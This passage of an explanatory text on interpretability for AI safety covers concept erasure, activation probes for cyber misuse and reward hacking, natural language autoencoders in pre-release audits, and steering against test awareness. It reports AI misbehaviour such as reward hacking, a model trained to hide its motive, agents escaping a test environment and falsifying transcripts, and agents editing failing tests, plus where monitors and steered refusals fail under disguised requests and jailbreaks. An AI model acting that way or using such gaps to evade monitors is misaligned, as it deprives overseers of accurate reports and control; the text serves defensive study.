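where μ is the overall average, d is the difference in means, and w = Σ⁻¹d is the direction of the most accurate probe in the earlier example of two clouds. The method thus reads along the probe's direction and edits along the difference in means. In that example, it replaces the first coordinate with the value one would estimate from the second. The clouds then have the same average, and the second coordinate doesn't change.

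Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers then did no better than chance at predicting the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The theorem promises nothing about nonlinear readers. Suppose one coordinate x is always 0 for true statements, while for false ones it is −1 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies. But two neurons can compute

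ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which is 0 for true statements and positive for false ones. The next MLP could therefore recover a concept that LEACE had "erased".

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score with equal averages for both classes can have an informative AUROC. In the example, x is higher for a random true statement than for a random false one 75% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.75. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, not to each group within it. The averages for men and women could be equal overall but differ in one direction among nurses and in the other among surgeons.

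The theorem also doesn't predict how erasing a concept will affect the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method with the same linear guarantee, raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). Since the two methods satisfy the same theorem but damage the model by different amounts, at least some of the damage must come from losing information other than part of speech.

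### Predicting an intervention in advance

A working picture can be useful without proof if it predicts the result of an intervention before anyone runs it. The prediction should be specific enough that it would be unlikely to come true if the picture were wrong. "The answer will change" is a poor prediction because many large edits would change the answer. A better prediction, from the workspace account, was that replacing "spider" with "ant" in the middle layers would change the number of legs from 8 to 6. The picture of weekdays as a continuous ring suggests that moving an activation halfway to the next day should noticeably change the predicted hour, but the hour barely changed, which counts against that picture.

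One successful prediction may not be enough to separate rival explanations. The swap should give 81 whether the network uses the carry feature or the feature is a parasite. Removing the feature should cause mistakes only if the network uses it and other components don't compensate.

Another way to test a claim about internal structure is to use it to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used alignment maps to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*). They first located an algorithm's variables using prompts the model had answered correctly. For each new prompt, they copied the matching part of its activation into several of the old prompts and checked whether the outputs agreed with the algorithm. The more often they agreed, the more likely the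 model was to have answered the new prompt correctly.

In one task, the model judged whether a price fell within a given range. When the researchers changed the currency from dollars to lira, their method predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for both the model's confidence and a probe on the last prompt token. It was the best method in eight of ten such tests. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, for which nobody has a detailed algorithm, the model's confidence did slightly better than their method. Some variables in early layers also passed the swap test but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

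A proposed algorithm or working picture loses support if random edits of the same size work as well, if the same kind of map fits an untrained network, or if the effect disappears with new names or wording, as it did for the nonlinear maps. For such failures to count, researchers need to fix the map, the place and size of the edit, and the expected output before the test. If they can switch to a more flexible map after each failure, an eventual match is weak evidence, because flexible maps could match an algorithm even to models with random weights.

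## Where safety monitors and interventions are placed

Where a safety team should read or change a model's activations depends on its goal. A monitor only reads, so it can use any activation that carries the relevant information, even along directions that later layers ignore. Steering needs a direction that later layers respond to, at a point in the text before the model has made its decision. Auditors, who investigate a model before its release, can put it into states that no prompt produces, but they shouldn't treat the resulting behaviour as proof that a prompt could cause it. When developers intervene on activations during training to change a behaviour, the change has to last after they stop intervening.

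### Probes for cyber misuse

Google DeepMind uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the development of such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model and score the user's input, not the reply. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of the service. A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

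The main difficulty was that Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Averaging a probe's score over all tokens fails when a short malicious request is buried in a long harmless text. Suppose ten tokens of a malicious request score 5 each, and 99,990 tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each. The average is −0.999, so the probe raises no alarm. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead gives 5. But a long harmless text has many more chances than a short one to produce a high score by accident.

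The researchers measured both kinds of error on very long prompts, most of which consisted of computer code:

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe that adds up the highest of each of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
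| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token window for further tests. All the probes in the table read the same layer, so the large differences come from how they combine tokens. A team that tried only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the information was missing from that layer.

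The chosen probe is much weaker against disguised requests. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Combining the two classifiers works better than using either one. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to the language model. When it sent about 8% of requests on, the combination had a lower overall error than the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. One such combination outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

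### Watching an agent at every token

When a model works as an agent over many steps, a monitor also has to identify where harm occurs. If the model refuses a malicious request, an alarm during the refusal would serve no purpose. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for this at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, scores every token that the company's Beam model reads or writes, and keeps a running memory of the conversation.

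One probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions. Each chunk was a single request, action or explanation, so a harmful request and the refusal that followed had different labels. Probes trained on one label per session were better at recognising that a session contained harm, but worse at locating it.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. This comparison favours the probe because a language-model judge labelled both the training and test data, so the probe had learned that judge's standards, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The test also left out chunks on which the judge couldn't reach a clear verdict. On a separate set of single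 requests, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed. The attacker had not been able to practise against the probe.

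The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of which involve an attack. Even if the probe caught all 100, it would raise about 5,600 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A developer could therefore use such a probe to choose which sessions to review more closely, but it would raise too many false alarms to justify banning users automatically.

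How much the probe slows the model depends on whether it has its own GPU. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. But output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe, so sharing the four GPUs is the better choice unless speed matters more than hardware cost.

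### Probes for reward hacking

Developers can also use probes to look for misconduct by the model itself, such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three open-weight models on three benchmarks for agents. The examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory, so some of this conduct is much milder than stealing answers.

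The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking a difference in means over simple, artificial code examples. To see what it represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Since neither passage resembles the code examples, the direction probably represents something like the general idea of cheating. A monitor that uses this direction might therefore raise false alarms when a model is only reading about cheating.

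Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says its probes caught cases of reward hacking that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and that they worked well beyond their training data. The company proposes using the probes' alarms to pause a run, or to find training tasks that encourage cheating because they are broken or impossible. Both uses would work even if the direction only reliably indicated reward hacking and didn't control it, because a person could still stop the run or repair the task.

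### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question its builders had in mind, and an auditor may not yet know what to ask. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a tool for this situation, which they developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models made from the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, training makes this error as small as possible:

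error = |h − ĥ|²

A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation. But the formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the first model for drifting too far from its starting point. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. The finished NLAs captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

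Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the auditors to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The auditors needed the NLA only for a lead, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

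In another case, a tool the auditors had rigged returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the influence of autoencoder features, also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

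Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an AI auditor the harder task of finding the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the auditor could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

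The auditor could learn different things from different layers. An NLA just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned flaws in the scoring system. One placed two-thirds of the way through described the model's specific habits but never mentioned the scoring system. An audit that reads only one layer can therefore detect a behaviour but miss its cause.

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a source the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers found these patterns by checking claims about the input text against the text itself, which they can't do for claims about a model's beliefs.

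The method is also too slow for continuous monitoring. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript requires generating five million tokens. Auditors have to choose which positions to read, and a probe that uses little compute could help with this.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Opus 4.6 by obtaining descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response, and counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in real coding sessions was 4%, but both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

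These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested. The relevant remark took up a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed it.

During the same audit, Anthropic steered the model away from suspecting a test. The auditors took the difference at every layer between activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations for a matched prompt. They then subtracted these vectors at every layer, at strengths of up to a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle of the network. The model's text generally stayed coherent at that strength. But the residual stream carries each change forward, so the accumulated change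 at the last layer may be much larger than a tenth.

On six of the nine safety evaluations, the model showed little sign of awareness before steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the NLA readings and the model's written remarks about tests. The fall in remarks is the better evidence because steering alters the same activations that the NLA reads, so the readings could fall even if the change had no effect on later layers.

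Rewriting the test prompts to look like real requests avoids this problem. In eleven evaluations, the rewritten prompts never gave higher NLA readings than the originals, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Auditors steer in this way to find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. The blackmail experiment with the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5 suggested that it sometimes does. Users can't reproduce the edited states, but this matters little because the auditors want to know what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. To rule out that the disturbance itself changed the behaviour, they also need to steer with random vectors of the same size as a comparison.

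### Steering a model in use

Steering a model that serves the public is more demanding, because it has to work in every conversation and any side effects reach users. One proposal is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents a personality trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure starts from a written description of the trait, collects two contrasting groups of activations and takes the difference between their means. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, and can also subtract it from the residual stream while the model writes, for example to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each of the five standard personality dimensions, and combined them by addition.

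Using one vector for both monitoring and intervention is convenient, but each use needs its own test. The personality vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues tested changed how models described themselves but not how they bet. A developer who checked such a vector only with a questionnaire could easily conclude that it worked. Each combination of vectors is worth testing too, because adding two of Hewitt's vectors produced a third, unrelated behaviour.

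Even effective steering can unintentionally weaken a related behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to stop four chat models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five ways of finding a steering direction, all meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests as well.

In the most successful case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from answering 43% of a difficult set of such requests to answering all of them. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, and its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have released the steered model.

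Jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, lowered the same model's safety score from 0.55 to 0.30. With jailbreaks, the score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30.

The method in the Llama example made its steering direction perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé show that this doesn't protect refusal under attack. One possible reason is that perpendicular directions can still affect the same output. Another is that jailbreaks move the activations to a region where the model relies on a different direction to refuse.

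### Why two laboratories changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that over the previous year it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems directly. It recommends checking progress on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real problem. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced his thinking.

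The Gemini probes are a good example of this approach because their misses, false alarms and cost can all be measured. The approach is harder to apply when nobody knows the right answer. For example, no proxy task can directly score a claim about what a model secretly believes, so researchers studying evaluation awareness could only check that their readings moved in the expected direction.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard selects for methods that beat a simple baseline, whether or not they add to anyone's understanding. It faults NLAs because no one can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the description may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But NLAs did help auditors find the mistranslated training data, and that finding remains valid even if many of the descriptions were wrong.

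Anthropic's reasons, which Lindsey set out on 3 December 2026, have more to do with the models. Most monitoring today relies on what a model writes, including its reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more, so Anthropic wants white-box monitors ready to take over some of the monitoring. It also expects interpretability to help explain incidents.

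In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators mainly had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. The agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, all on a small scale. By the time of the investigation, nobody could run the main model involved, and neither report on the incident mentions anyone reading its activations.

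The incident is stronger evidence that saved activations would have helped the investigation afterwards than that white-box monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day earlier if it had been running. In the investigation, rerunning a falsified transcript through the model would have produced activations for the falsified text. Activations saved at the time could have exposed the changes, since an algorithm such as SIPIT can recover the original text from them.

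### Catching and reducing one behaviour

Suppose a developer finds that a coding agent sometimes edits a failing test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. The developer wants to detect this behavior and then make it less frequent.

Catching an agent that edits a test without a good reason requires only reading the model's internals. The developer labels individual steps in past sessions, including many in which the agent edits a test for a good reason, such as an error in the test. Without these examples, a probe might learn to detect any edit to a test. The developer then trains simple probes at several layers, tries several ways of combining information across tokens, and compares the results with those of a language model that reads the text. The final comparison uses sessions that are longer than those in the training data and come from different projects.

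Suppose the agent runs 100,000 sessions a day and cheats in 2% of them. A probe that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions raises 1,800 correct alarms and 980 false ones. The developer passes all 2,780 to a language model, which confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 1,710 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and the language model reads less than 3% of the sessions.

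The quickest way to reduce the harm is to act on the alarms by blocking the edit or asking the agent to try again. This gives some control without a control direction, as does Kortukov and colleagues' method of discarding unwanted sentences. But this approach doesn't address the cause and has to keep running.

To find the cause, the developer could apply an NLA to a few dozen confirmed cases, at the tokens just before the agent decides to edit the test. If the descriptions keep mentioning impossible tasks, the developer would then check whether the training tasks were impossible. Repairing those tasks and retraining would be the best remedy, because it needs no hook once the model is in use. If the tasks were sound, the developer could try training the model to reflect honestly on such situations, as in Anthropic's experiments with Haiku 4.5.

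Steering would be my last choice for a permanent fix, but it may be useful while the developer prepares the new training run.

The steering vector should come from activations recorded before the decision, and a difference in means is a better starting point than the probe's weights. The developer would compare it with random vectors of the same length, then check that the agent still edits tests that are wrong, writes working code and refuses harmful requests, including under jailbreaks.

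After retraining, the developer removes the steering vector and counts how often the agent cheats on new tasks. Training a model against a monitor's score can make the monitor less accurate, so the score should stay out of the training objective. The retrained model's activations may also have shifted, so the probe needs new labelled sessions before anyone trusts its alarms again. If alarms drop but reviewers still find improperly edited tests in 2% of sessions, the training has affected the probe but not the agent's behaviour.
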